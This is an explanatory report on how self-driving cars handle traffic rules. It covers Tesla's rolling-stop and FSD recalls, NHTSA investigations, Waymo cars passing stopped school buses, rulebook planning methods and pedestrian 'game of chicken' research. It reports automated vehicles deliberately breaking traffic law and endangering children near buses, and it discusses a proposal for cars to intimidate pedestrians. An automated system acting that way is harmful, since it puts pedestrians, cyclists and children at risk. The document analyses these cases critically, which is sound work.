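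Accounts differ on which profiles allowed rolling stops. Reuters reported that drivers had to opt in by choosing the Assertive profile, but Nedelea wrote in *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (2022) that two of the three profiles allowed them. If Nedelea is right, drivers could get the feature without choosing the boldest style. Rolling stops also arrived a year before the profiles, so for most of the feature's 15 months, drivers could not have consented to it by choosing a profile.

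Tesla met NHTSA about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022, decided on the recall on 20 January and filed the report a week later. The company claims on its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, that it acted "proactively". The remedy was an update that disabled rolling stops "in all FSD Profiles", according to release notes reproduced by Teslarati. Tesla kept the profiles, and by October 2024 it had renamed them Chill, Standard and Hurry, according to Tesla North's *2024.32.30 Release Notes* (2024). Tesla has since added a slower profile, Sloth, and a faster one, Mad Max.

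### Was it a defect?

The feature had worked as Tesla intended. But according to Reuters, NHTSA said the law against selling cars with unreasonably dangerous defects also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe". In the filing, Tesla accepted that entering an all-way stop without halting "may increase the risk of collision". Neither Tesla nor NHTSA gave a figure for the increase.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. But according to the filing, the feature allowed speeds of up to 5.6 mph. At that speed, a car carries almost eight times as much energy into a collision as it does at 2 mph.

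Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars for Forbes, made a fuller case against the agency in his blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022) and the discussion below it. Templeton thinks that NHTSA's job is to decide whether a car is safe to sell, and that enforcing traffic law would be a new power. The agency has never banned cars that can do 100 mph, or cruise control that a driver can set to that speed. Any ordinary car will drive through a stop sign unless the driver brakes, whereas Tesla's system braked for the driver, and NHTSA objected that it didn't brake to a full stop.

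The cruise-control comparison leaves out who decides when to break the law. A driver who sets cruise control to 100 mph knows what the car is about to do, but with rolling stops, the driver chose a profile once and the software then decided when to roll through a stop. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made this objection in a remark that a reader quoted under Templeton's post. He said that people who selected the mode had no idea what they were agreeing to, yet would be liable if the car hit a child or a cyclist.

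Templeton agreed that many users did not know their cars could roll through stop signs. But he replied that they had knowingly agreed to supervise a prototype that did thousands of illegal and dangerous things, of which only the rolling stop was deliberate. This reply also weakens his case, because the feature's safety depended on the car correctly judging that a junction was empty, and the more mistakes the prototype made, the less anyone could trust that judgement.

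Templeton pointed out that a car at this speed can stop in 1.1 feet, or about 34 centimetres. That is right for an emergency stop on a dry road, measured from when the brakes engage. Before that, the car travels another 1.25 metres if the software takes half a second to react, or almost four metres if a human supervisor takes a second and a half. Another reader objected that a car on black ice would slide ten times as far, and none of Tesla's seven conditions concerned the road surface.

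Koopman worried mainly about the software's perception. Koopman told Tom Krisher of the Associated Press that four-way stops often protect places where children cross without a crossing guard, and that the software might decide a child in the road was not "relevant". Requiring a speed limit of 30 mph on every approach makes a violent crash less likely, but it also confines rolling stops to quieter streets, where children are more likely to be about. Alain Kornhauser of Princeton University, in comments carried by the television station WHDH, saw the recall as a sign that NHTSA was doing its job.

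### What crash data show about stop signs

Templeton also argued that rolling through is normal in many other countries, which rarely use stop signs. They rely on yield signs, where drivers may keep moving if nobody else has priority, or on roundabouts, which drivers can take at nearly full speed when clear. Templeton added that these countries have better safety records than the United States. Koopman would accept part of the comparison, having told Krisher that passing a stop sign at 5.6 mph amounts to treating it as a yield sign.

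National safety records are weak evidence here because countries also differ in their speeds, road layouts and driver training. Studies that compare the same junctions before and after a sign change are more informative. *CMF / CRF Details*, from the US Federal Highway Administration's CMF Clearinghouse database, reports a 1989 study by McGee and Blankenship in which crashes rose by 127% after stop signs were replaced with yield signs. This counts against Templeton, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its adjusted standard error is 126 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no increase and with crashes more than quadrupling.

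There is better evidence that all-way stops prevent crashes. A 2010 study by Simpson and Hummer in the CMF Clearinghouse found that crashes fell by 68% when 53 junctions in North Carolina changed from stop signs on two approaches to signs on all of them. Lovell and Hauer (1986) studied the same change and found 75% fewer angle crashes, in which vehicles on crossing paths collide, and 43% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

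These reductions don't show that the final drop from 5.6 mph to zero matters. The researchers compared types of sign, not full stops with rolling ones, and presumably very few drivers at those junctions stopped completely, since very few do elsewhere by Tesla's count. Much of the benefit may come from everyone slowing down and looking. If so, a car that reliably does both keeps most of it. Testing that would require comparing full and rolling stops at the same kind of junction when nobody else is near, and neither side in the dispute offered such a comparison.

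Stopping fully may have a downside too. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11467542*, the owner of a 2018 Model 3 told the agency that other drivers had constantly honked at the car and passed it aggressively since the recall. The owner wanted NHTSA to concentrate on safety and leave traffic law to others. One complaint cannot show that crashes increased, but it describes a real trade-off. Where most people roll through stop signs, a car that stops fully surprises the driver behind.

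The evidence doesn't prove Musk's claim that there was no safety issue, but it doesn't show that the feature was dangerous either. NHTSA's position is easier to defend as a judgement about who should bear an uncertain risk. The feature saved the people in the car a couple of seconds, while some of the risk fell on pedestrians and cyclists who had not agreed to it.

### The 2023 recall: "laws or customs"

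A year later NHTSA objected to a wider set of behaviours. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 cars, which was every car with FSD Beta installed or about to be installed. Tesla wrote that in rare circumstances the software could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened. It named four situations:

- driving or turning through certain junctions on a stale yellow light, meaning one that has been yellow for some time
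- the "perceived duration" of the car's halt at certain stop signs, particularly when the junction is clear
- adjusting speed in certain zones where the limit changes, given the signs the car detects and the speed offset the driver has set
- changing out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight on

Tesla's wording on stop signs suggests that the car did halt, but for what someone considered too short a time. *Regulators force Tesla to recall 363,000 'Full Self-Driving' vehicles* (Krisher, 2023) reports that NHTSA described the problem more bluntly, as failing to come to a complete stop. The two descriptions imply different faults. A car that halts too briefly has a badly chosen threshold, whereas one that never halts is still doing what Tesla had agreed to end a year earlier.

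The phrase "laws or customs" also combines two standards that can conflict. At an empty junction, the law requires a full stop but custom often allows a roll, so following one can mean violating the other. NHTSA's own finding mentioned only the law, saying its tests had shown an unreasonable risk because of "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws".

NHTSA told Tesla of its concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. Musk publicly complained that calling a remote software update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" Tesla thus changed the software without NHTSA having to prove in court that the old behaviour was unsafe.

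For yellow lights, Tesla's release notes, *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, describe the remedy as a "tradeoff framework" for deciding whether to stop or continue. The software estimates how hard the car must brake to stop, how long it needs to enter and leave the junction, and how far across it will be when the light turns red.

In a hypothetical case, a car is doing 50 km/h, 25 metres from the stop line, and the light will turn red in two seconds. To stop at the line, the car must brake at about 3.9 metres per second squared, which is hard enough to startle the passengers and perhaps the driver behind. If it continues, it crosses the line after 1.8 seconds, while the light is still yellow. But it will be less than three metres into the junction when the light turns red, and if the junction is 20 metres wide, it needs another 1.2 seconds to reach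 the far side. Continuing is legal in many places, but whether it is wise depends on how much weight the software gives to 1.2 seconds in the path of cross traffic compared with the risk and discomfort of braking hard. Tesla said its new method should make the car's handling of yellow lights more "human-like", but it did not publish the weights.

### The 2025 investigation

NHTSA was still concerned about traffic violations after the second recall. On 7 October 2025 it opened preliminary evaluation PE25012, which covers about 2.88 million Teslas. In the opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency counted 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

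Two kinds of violation were most common. In the first, cars entered junctions against a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of problems at red lights, plus six crash reports from the company, four involving injuries. In the second, cars crossed into oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. NHTSA had another 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports of this. Less often, cars went straight on from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes meant for going straight. The 2023 recall was supposed to have improved how cars behaved in turn-only lanes. Raj Rajkumar, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon, told Krisher at the time that he doubted a software update could fix everything on NHTSA's list.

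By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 when it opened the investigation, and was also asking about violations at railway crossings. Its most detailed question was about crashes, and Tesla was slow to answer it. Tesla expected to process ten incidents a week, according to an extension memo NHTSA issued in January 2026. In March the agency agreed to receive the crash timelines and explanations in stages, with the last due on 17 April (NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026)).

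The case was still a preliminary evaluation in early September 2026, with no recall, according to an article on the Chinese news site Sina, *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). It had already passed the agency's eight-month target. By early December there was no news that the agency had upgraded or closed it.

The PE25012 investigation gives some support to Templeton's view that the deliberate violation was not the most dangerous thing the software did. Its opening file lists 14 crashes, while no crashes are known to have resulted from rolling stops. These counts exaggerate the contrast, though, because PE25012 covers about 54 times as many cars.

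### Telling a choice from a malfunction

A rolling stop was a deliberate violation: the car detected the stop sign, but its designers had decided that it did not always have to stop fully. In a malfunction, the car breaks a rule that its designers wanted it to keep. Its perception may have failed, for instance by missing the sign, or its planner may have produced a bad manoeuvre despite accurate information about the road.

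A chosen violation is easier to remedy than a malfunction. Tesla ended rolling stops within weeks by switching off the feature, whereas engineers fixing a malfunction must find the cause and then show that the new software has removed it. A chosen violation also reveals more about the maker's priorities. The seven conditions show how Tesla weighed time against the law at empty junctions, while a car that runs a red light because it misread the signal shows nothing about how Tesla values obeying red lights.

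Some of the cars in PE25012 stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction. Sina's article claims that investigators took this as a sign that the cars had decided wrongly, since they had evidently seen the light. NHTSA drew no such conclusion in its opening document, and at least three explanations fit. The car may have recognised the red light at first and then mistaken a neighbouring lane's green arrow for its own signal. It may have seen the red light throughout but treated it like a stop sign, which a driver may pass after stopping. Or someone may have decided that the car could go when the junction looked clear, although nothing in the file suggests this.

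Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. This clustering suggests a malfunction, perhaps caused by the signal layout or a map error, because a deliberate policy of running red lights should show up at many junctions. Repetition alone would not distinguish the two, since a design choice and a systematic error can both recur.

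To tell the explanations apart, an investigator needs to know what the car perceived, what it planned and what its makers intended. NHTSA asked Tesla for the first two in a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation. The timeline had to include the signals and lane markings the software detected, whether it detected them correctly, whether they conflicted with its map, what it showed the driver and what manoeuvre it was planning. The agency also asked why Tesla had made any related software changes, which might reveal what the company intended.

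When a neural network has learned to drive from human examples, even complete logs may not show whether a violation was a design choice or a malfunction. Suppose such a network rolls through stop signs because most people in its training data did. Nobody wrote seven conditions for rolling through, so the violation wasn't chosen the way Tesla's feature was. But the network is reproducing its examples correctly, and engineers who notice the behavior and leave it in place have made a choice. Waymo's school-bus fault also fell between a design choice and a malfunction, because the software had acquired a priority that no one seems to have chosen.

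The public usually has much less information than NHTSA. A video of a Tesla speeding past a school can show how fast it was going but not whether it had read the sign. Federal crash reports could supply what is missing, but Tesla blacks out important parts of them. In July 2025 a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and hit a Honda, whose 82-year-old driver died. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched news reports to federal records and found that Tesla had told NHTSA it had verified that driver assistance was on and held data from the car. Local coverage had not mentioned driver assistance.

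Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether the system in that car was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. They also cannot tell whether the software missed the sign, detected it but failed to brake, or was never meant to stop there. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla also redacted its explanations of two fatal crashes in which its cars were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes whose federal records are redacted.

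## What the car does when traffic rules conflict

Suppose a van stops to deliver a parcel, blocking the only lane on its side of a city street. A double yellow line separates that lane from oncoming traffic, and drivers in the United States may not cross it to overtake. A self-driving car behind the van can wait and hold up everyone behind it, or it can cross the line.

Waymo gives almost exactly this case as an example of conflicting rules. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, the company's Chris Ludwick says drivers should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. A human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. One San Francisco passenger told Bindley she had once spent several minutes in a Waymo behind a double-parked car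 while people unloaded furniture. She now finds that the cars go round, sometimes closer than a human driver would, as part of a wider shift in Waymo's driving style.

The rule against crossing the line is the firmer of Ludwick's two rules. Crossing is a clear violation, while a car that waits behind the van is arguably breaking no rule, because the van's driver caused the obstruction. The main reason to cross is to save other people's time. Ludwick gave no conditions for crossing, such as how long the car waits first or how much clear road it must see ahead.

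### The line as a constraint or a cost

Two Stanford engineers, Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a similar case almost a decade earlier. Their car drives on a two-lane road with a shoulder, and an obstacle blocks its lane. The basic cost function has only two terms:

cost = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

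A high C₁ keeps the car close to the centre of its lane, and a high C₂ keeps the steering gentle. Avoiding collisions is a constraint, so the car may not risk a collision for the sake of smoothness. The remaining choice is how to treat the edges of the lane.

If the edges are constraints too, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there. Standing still satisfies every constraint, so the software never has to relax one. Gerdes and Thornton point out that the stopped car and the obstacle then form a longer obstacle for the next driver.

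If crossing an edge carries a penalty instead, the car can compare it with the penalty for being stuck. In an invented example, the penalty is 60 points for crossing and one point for each second of waiting. The car then crosses if it expects to wait more than a minute, so it also has to guess when the van's driver will come back. Gerdes and Thornton would vary the penalty for crossing with the road. It can be low where the markings allow overtaking, but it should stay high where the car could not see oncoming traffic in time, and the car might use the shoulder there.

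Constraints can also conflict so that no trajectory satisfies them all, for example when the car can avoid a crash only by crossing the line. Engineers handle this with soft constraints, which the car normally obeys but can violate at a very high penalty when it cannot satisfy every constraint. They can rank the constraints by giving some higher penalties than others. Gerdes and Thornton give the highest priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, followed by collisions with other vehicles, then objects.

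Gerdes and Thornton considered adding obedience to traffic law as a fourth item, but concluded that it may work better as a cost. They argue that human drivers already treat traffic laws as guidelines and routinely cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Cars that never did so would slow everyone down, and the public might not accept them. This argument is about what people tolerate and doesn't show that crossing is safe. Gerdes and Thornton also admit that programming cars to bend the law systematically is "somewhat unsettling".

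Gerdes later took a stricter view, based on what a company can defend in court rather than what other drivers expect. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), which describes work with Ford, he said that a car should break traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision. If nobody is coming the other way, it may cross the double line to avoid hitting a cyclist. But a car can avoid hitting a parked van by braking, so under this rule it should wait behind the van unless local law makes an exception for obstructions.

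A car that crosses a double yellow line to get around an obstacle must also choose how far to go over. In the New Atlas article *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*, Thornton described two options. The car can pass as close to the obstacle as possible, which keeps the violation small but may be very uncomfortable for the person in the passenger seat, or it can move well into the opposite lane and leave plenty of room. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports tests of these design choices with a real vehicle on an obstructed road with such a line.

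### Rulebooks

If a car weights its rules, a long enough delay can always outweigh the rule against crossing the line. Ranking the rules instead can prevent this. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a four-step method for ranking rules that they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars.

1. The software considers a set of possible outcomes. Each outcome covers the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car's own trajectory.
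2. Each rule gives each outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above it. A yes-or-no score would be less useful, because a car that had to speed up briefly to escape a danger would have no reason to slow down again.
3. The designers rank the rules. The ranking may be only a partial order, which means that some pairs of rules have no ranking between them.
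4. The software compares outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

In symbols, where r(x) is the score that rule r gives to outcome x:

x is at least as good as y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is some r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

When every rule has its own place in the ranking, the software compares outcomes the way we put words in alphabetical order. It starts with the top rule and moves to the next only if the outcomes tie. Even if every outcome is terrible, it still picks the least bad one.

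Censi and colleagues apply this to a car that meets an obstacle. Their rule against getting stuck always ranks at least as high as the others, so the car always passes the obstacle, and the ranking only affects how it does so. The van example below also includes a ranking that puts the rule against crossing the line above the rule against getting stuck. The scores in the example are invented, and there is no oncoming traffic.

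| Outcome | Collision | Distance over the line | Time stuck behind the van | Shortfall from 1 metre of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 m | 180 s | 0 m |
| Tight pass | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 s | 0.6 m |
| Wide pass | 0 | 1.4 m | 0 s | 0 m |

Suppose the ranking is collision, line, time stuck, clearance. All three outcomes tie on collision. Waiting has the lowest score for the line, so the car waits, and the software never compares the scores for time stuck or clearance.

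Swapping the line and the time stuck in the ranking rules out waiting, which scores 180 on time while both passes score zero. The car then chooses between the passes by the line and makes the tight one. If clearance also ranks above the line, the car makes the wide pass. The van, the road and the scores are the same in all three cases.

If the designers decide that limiting time stuck matters more than staying inside the line or keeping clearance, but don't rank those two against each other, the car must pass, but neither way of passing counts as better. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator could set the few most important priorities and let each manufacturer decide the rest.

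### What a ranking leaves open

Under a strict ranking, no amount of a lower-ranked violation can outweigh a higher-ranked one. If staying out of the other lane ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits behind the van whether the delay is three minutes or three hours. If the order is reversed, it crosses the line to save a single second. Designers can soften this second ranking by changing how delay is scored, for instance by counting the first minute behind the van as zero. The car then waits up to a minute and crosses if it expects a longer delay, as it did in the example with a 60-point penalty. Designers still have to judge how much delay justifies crossing, but they do so when they define a violation instead of when they set a weight.

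The collision rule also needs a threshold below which it ignores differences in risk. Passing a van is usually slightly riskier than waiting behind it, so if the top-priority rule counted every difference, the car would hardly ever pass. Somebody has to choose the threshold, as with a constraint on risk.

Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In a test where the car had to change lanes near a junction, they merged a rule that penalised changing lanes too close to the junction with one that penalised sharp turning. Changing the rules' relative weights changed the car's path.

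In another test, they used a ranking to express a judgement about blame. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and both moved slowly towards the car. The car was doing 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road, even though the impact was harder.

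nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups. They consider only human safety at the top to be beyond dispute. In their view, engineers should not settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, which belong in national or global regulations after a public debate.

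Newer research planners combine ranks and weights. *Mosaic* (2026) discards unsafe trajectories and then takes a weighted average of the rest, which is in effect a rulebook with two ranks. The large fixed penalty in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) resembles the soft constraints that Gerdes and Thornton describe.

### How a courtesy rule sent cars past school buses

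When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must stop and wait until it is no longer signaling. Waymo's recall 25E084 of December 2025 concerned cars that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while it was still signaling.

The feature Waymo added to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles is normally useful, because a robotaxi blocking a bus that is trying to pull out should move. But after the August 2025 change to the prediction software, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because their software classified them as being in the way.

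Waymo has not said that its software uses a rulebook, but the same terms describe the fault. Staying put had a violation score of zero on the school bus rule and more than zero on the courtesy rule. Driving on had the opposite scores. The car drove on, so the courtesy rule had priority over the school bus rule.

The faulty ranking may have been in the software long before anyone saw it. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only after the August release, although the courtesy feature was older. If the earlier software never classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, the two rules never conflicted, and the cars' behaviour could not have shown which rule ranked higher.

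The new prediction was presumably often wrong too. A bus letting children off is not trying to leave, so a waiting car does not hold it up. Either a correct prediction or a correct ranking would have kept the car in place. Waymo's fix, as the company describes it, corrects the ranking.

In its filing, Waymo stressed that the sensors for detecting people kept working while a car drove past a bus. That lowers the danger to a child in plain view. But a child can step out from behind the bus, where the car's sensors may not reach, and stopping protects that child even if the car hasn't detected them.

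### Atlanta and Austin

NHTSA began its investigation, PE25013, on 17 October 2025 with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after an incident in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and passed the arm at the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. It then turned left across the front of the bus and drove past the stop arm on the other side. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates the incident to 22 September. Waymo gives the same date for the first event it knows of that the fault caused, in which a car slowed to 5 mph before driving on, so the two may be the same event.

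The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 more such cases to NHTSA. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school.

Those five cases are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations.

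But the violations continued. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the district repeated its request for a pause.

### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

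Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle went past. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

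The car stopped and went on only after a person wrongly told it that the rule did not apply. In rulebook terms, the false answer set the violation score for passing the bus to zero, so changing the order of the rules would not have helped.

The case still involves a value judgement, because the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. A wrong "Yes" would have briefly delayed an empty car, while a wrong "No" sent it past children who were boarding. Waymo could require stronger evidence for "No", such as a second person's agreement, but cars would then wait more. Almost six weeks before this incident, in its December information request, NHTSA had asked how remote assistants decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped school bus.

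Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. But one morning on one street is weak evidence of how often each passes stopped school buses. A proper comparison requires the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met and the number they passed, and NHTSA asked Waymo for both.

The NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, and intends to issue safety recommendations.

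### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix had worked and what caused the incidents that came after it. NHTSA wrote that it knew of "a large number of reported incidents" and that most of those it had identified in PE25013 happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations.

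Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential, which makes "most" hard to interpret. Waymo's cars ran the faulty software widely for only about two months, but almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 12 in the nine or so school months that followed, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by almost three quarters. Still, the incidents after the fix show that the update did not end the problem.

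Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports the same claim. If it is true, the cars have probably improved, since March to November includes much of two school terms. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it. The first event in Waymo's recall filing did not lead to a citation, and the company found it by monitoring its cars. Waymo did not say how many times its cars had passed a stopped bus since March, which would be more informative.

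### Patching one priority at a time

Waymo's update settled a conflict between two rules. A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nuTonomy's 15 rules form 105 pairs, and the 200 that Censi and colleagues expected to need would form 19,900. Most pairs either never conflict or have an obvious answer, but the school bus fault shows that a pair can look harmless until a change elsewhere in the software brings it into conflict.

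Later recalls also dealt with one situation each. In May 2026, Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. As in the school bus case, the car detected a reason to stop but kept going. The next recall concerned closed motorway construction zones, and the planned remedy was software that detects such zones and avoids entering them, according to NHTSA.

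A patch for one conflict can also unintentionally determine how the car handles another. Waymo's update ranks staying still for a school bus above moving out of the way of other vehicles. If an ambulance comes up behind a waiting robotaxi, the same ranking could keep the robotaxi in the ambulance's path. Staying still may well be the right choice while children are crossing, but it is a separate judgement from the one that prompted the recall.

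The delivery van case shows why a broader patch would also be risky. With both the van and the bus, a rule against being in the way competes with a rule that keeps the car where it is. Raising the priority of not obstructing traffic would make the car more likely to go round the van, which many people want, but also more likely to pass the bus, which nobody wants. Nothing in Waymo's filing suggests that this happened, but the risk means that the software has to take account of why the road is blocked.

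Censi and colleagues want regulators to help write a complete ranking of the rules, which would let engineers look for badly ordered pairs before a car encounters them. Such a ranking would not have prevented the incident on East Oltorf Street, where the car acted on a false answer. For the recall query, the cause of each later incident therefore matters more than the number of incidents. The update failed if the cars were still moving to get out of the way. If they went on because a person or a sensor misread the bus's signals, the update may have done what Waymo intended, and the recall was too narrow.

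## Assertiveness: who yields to whom

Traffic rules settle who goes first in some situations, and road users settle the rest by watching each other. At a junction, for example, one driver edges forward, another slows slightly, and the first one goes. Assertiveness is how readily a car takes a gap, a turn or a right of way in such moments instead of waiting for others. Research on robots much slower than cars showed that a machine that gives way to everyone may never get anywhere, so a self-driving car probably needs some assertiveness, even though waiting looks safe.

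### The frozen robot

A robot crossing a crowded room typically predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids those places. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, when the crowd is dense enough, the planner finds no safe path forward, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

Trautman and Krause argue that the planner fails because it treats people's movements as fixed, whatever the robot does. People make room for each other, so a gap that is too narrow now will often widen when someone approaches it. A more precise forecast should free some of the space that a vague one blocks around each person, but Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem.

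The same thing can happen on a motorway slip road. Suppose the cars in the nearest lane are two seconds apart and a merging car needs a three-second gap. A planner that predicts every driver will hold their speed will find no gap long enough, however accurate its measurements. A human driver indicates and draws level with a space, and usually someone lets them in.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built a planner that forecasts everyone's path together, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate forecast for each person. It then takes each combination of paths and multiplies its likelihood by a factor for every pair at every moment:

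factor = 1 − α × exp(−distance ÷ 2h²)

Here h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the margin applies. With α at 1, the factor is zero if two people would be in the same spot and close to one if they are far apart, so combinations with near-collisions become very unlikely. The robot then follows its own path in the most likely combination, so in effect it relies on other people to help avoid collisions.

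The researchers tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where the robot had to travel six metres through unscripted crowds of customers. Over 488 completed runs, a planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version with it. That version did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how people moved. Failing to make room for the robot would also lead only to a bump, whereas a car that wrongly relies on a cyclist to slow down may kill the cyclist.

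### The crossing as a game of chicken

People also adapt to what they know about the vehicle. Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, modelled a crossing without a traffic light as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does.

Some invented numbers show how the game works. Waiting for a car to pass costs a pedestrian five seconds, and the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing five million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile if

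probability that the car fails to stop × 5,000,000 seconds < 5 seconds

which means a probability below one in a million. A pedestrian cannot be that sure of a human driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone. If the car's software always stops for people, and the car has room to do so, the pedestrian can step out every time.

Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity around self-driving cars, according to UC Santa Cruz. This would slow the cars in cities and could put people off using them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050 for this reason. But he also thinks the change could help cities become more pedestrian-oriented. Whether a car that always yields has failed depends partly on whether its passengers' time should count for more than pedestrians' time.

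The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the model assumes pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. As long as most cars have human drivers, a pedestrian who can't tell has good reason to wait. Pedestrians are therefore more likely to wait for a self-driving car that looks ordinary than for a robotaxi with sensors on its roof.

There is some evidence that people would take advantage of self-driving cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a 2022 survey by Zhao and colleagues of 493 people in Australia. Respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers, and they saw less risk in doing so. But they were answering a questionnaire, and may be less willing to step in front of a real car.

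### Playing chicken with a real vehicle

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a policy under which the vehicle does not always yield. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach to a crossing point into short turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to go slow or fast. The model measures every outcome, including a collision, in seconds. The best strategy for each side is random. The chance of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as the two get closer, but neither side becomes certain to yield.

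A car that follows this strategy must occasionally keep going when a pedestrian does too, because pedestrians soon stop yielding to a threat that the car never carries out. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could come uncomfortably close to pedestrians instead of hitting them, which may be enough to make people give way and would do far less harm.

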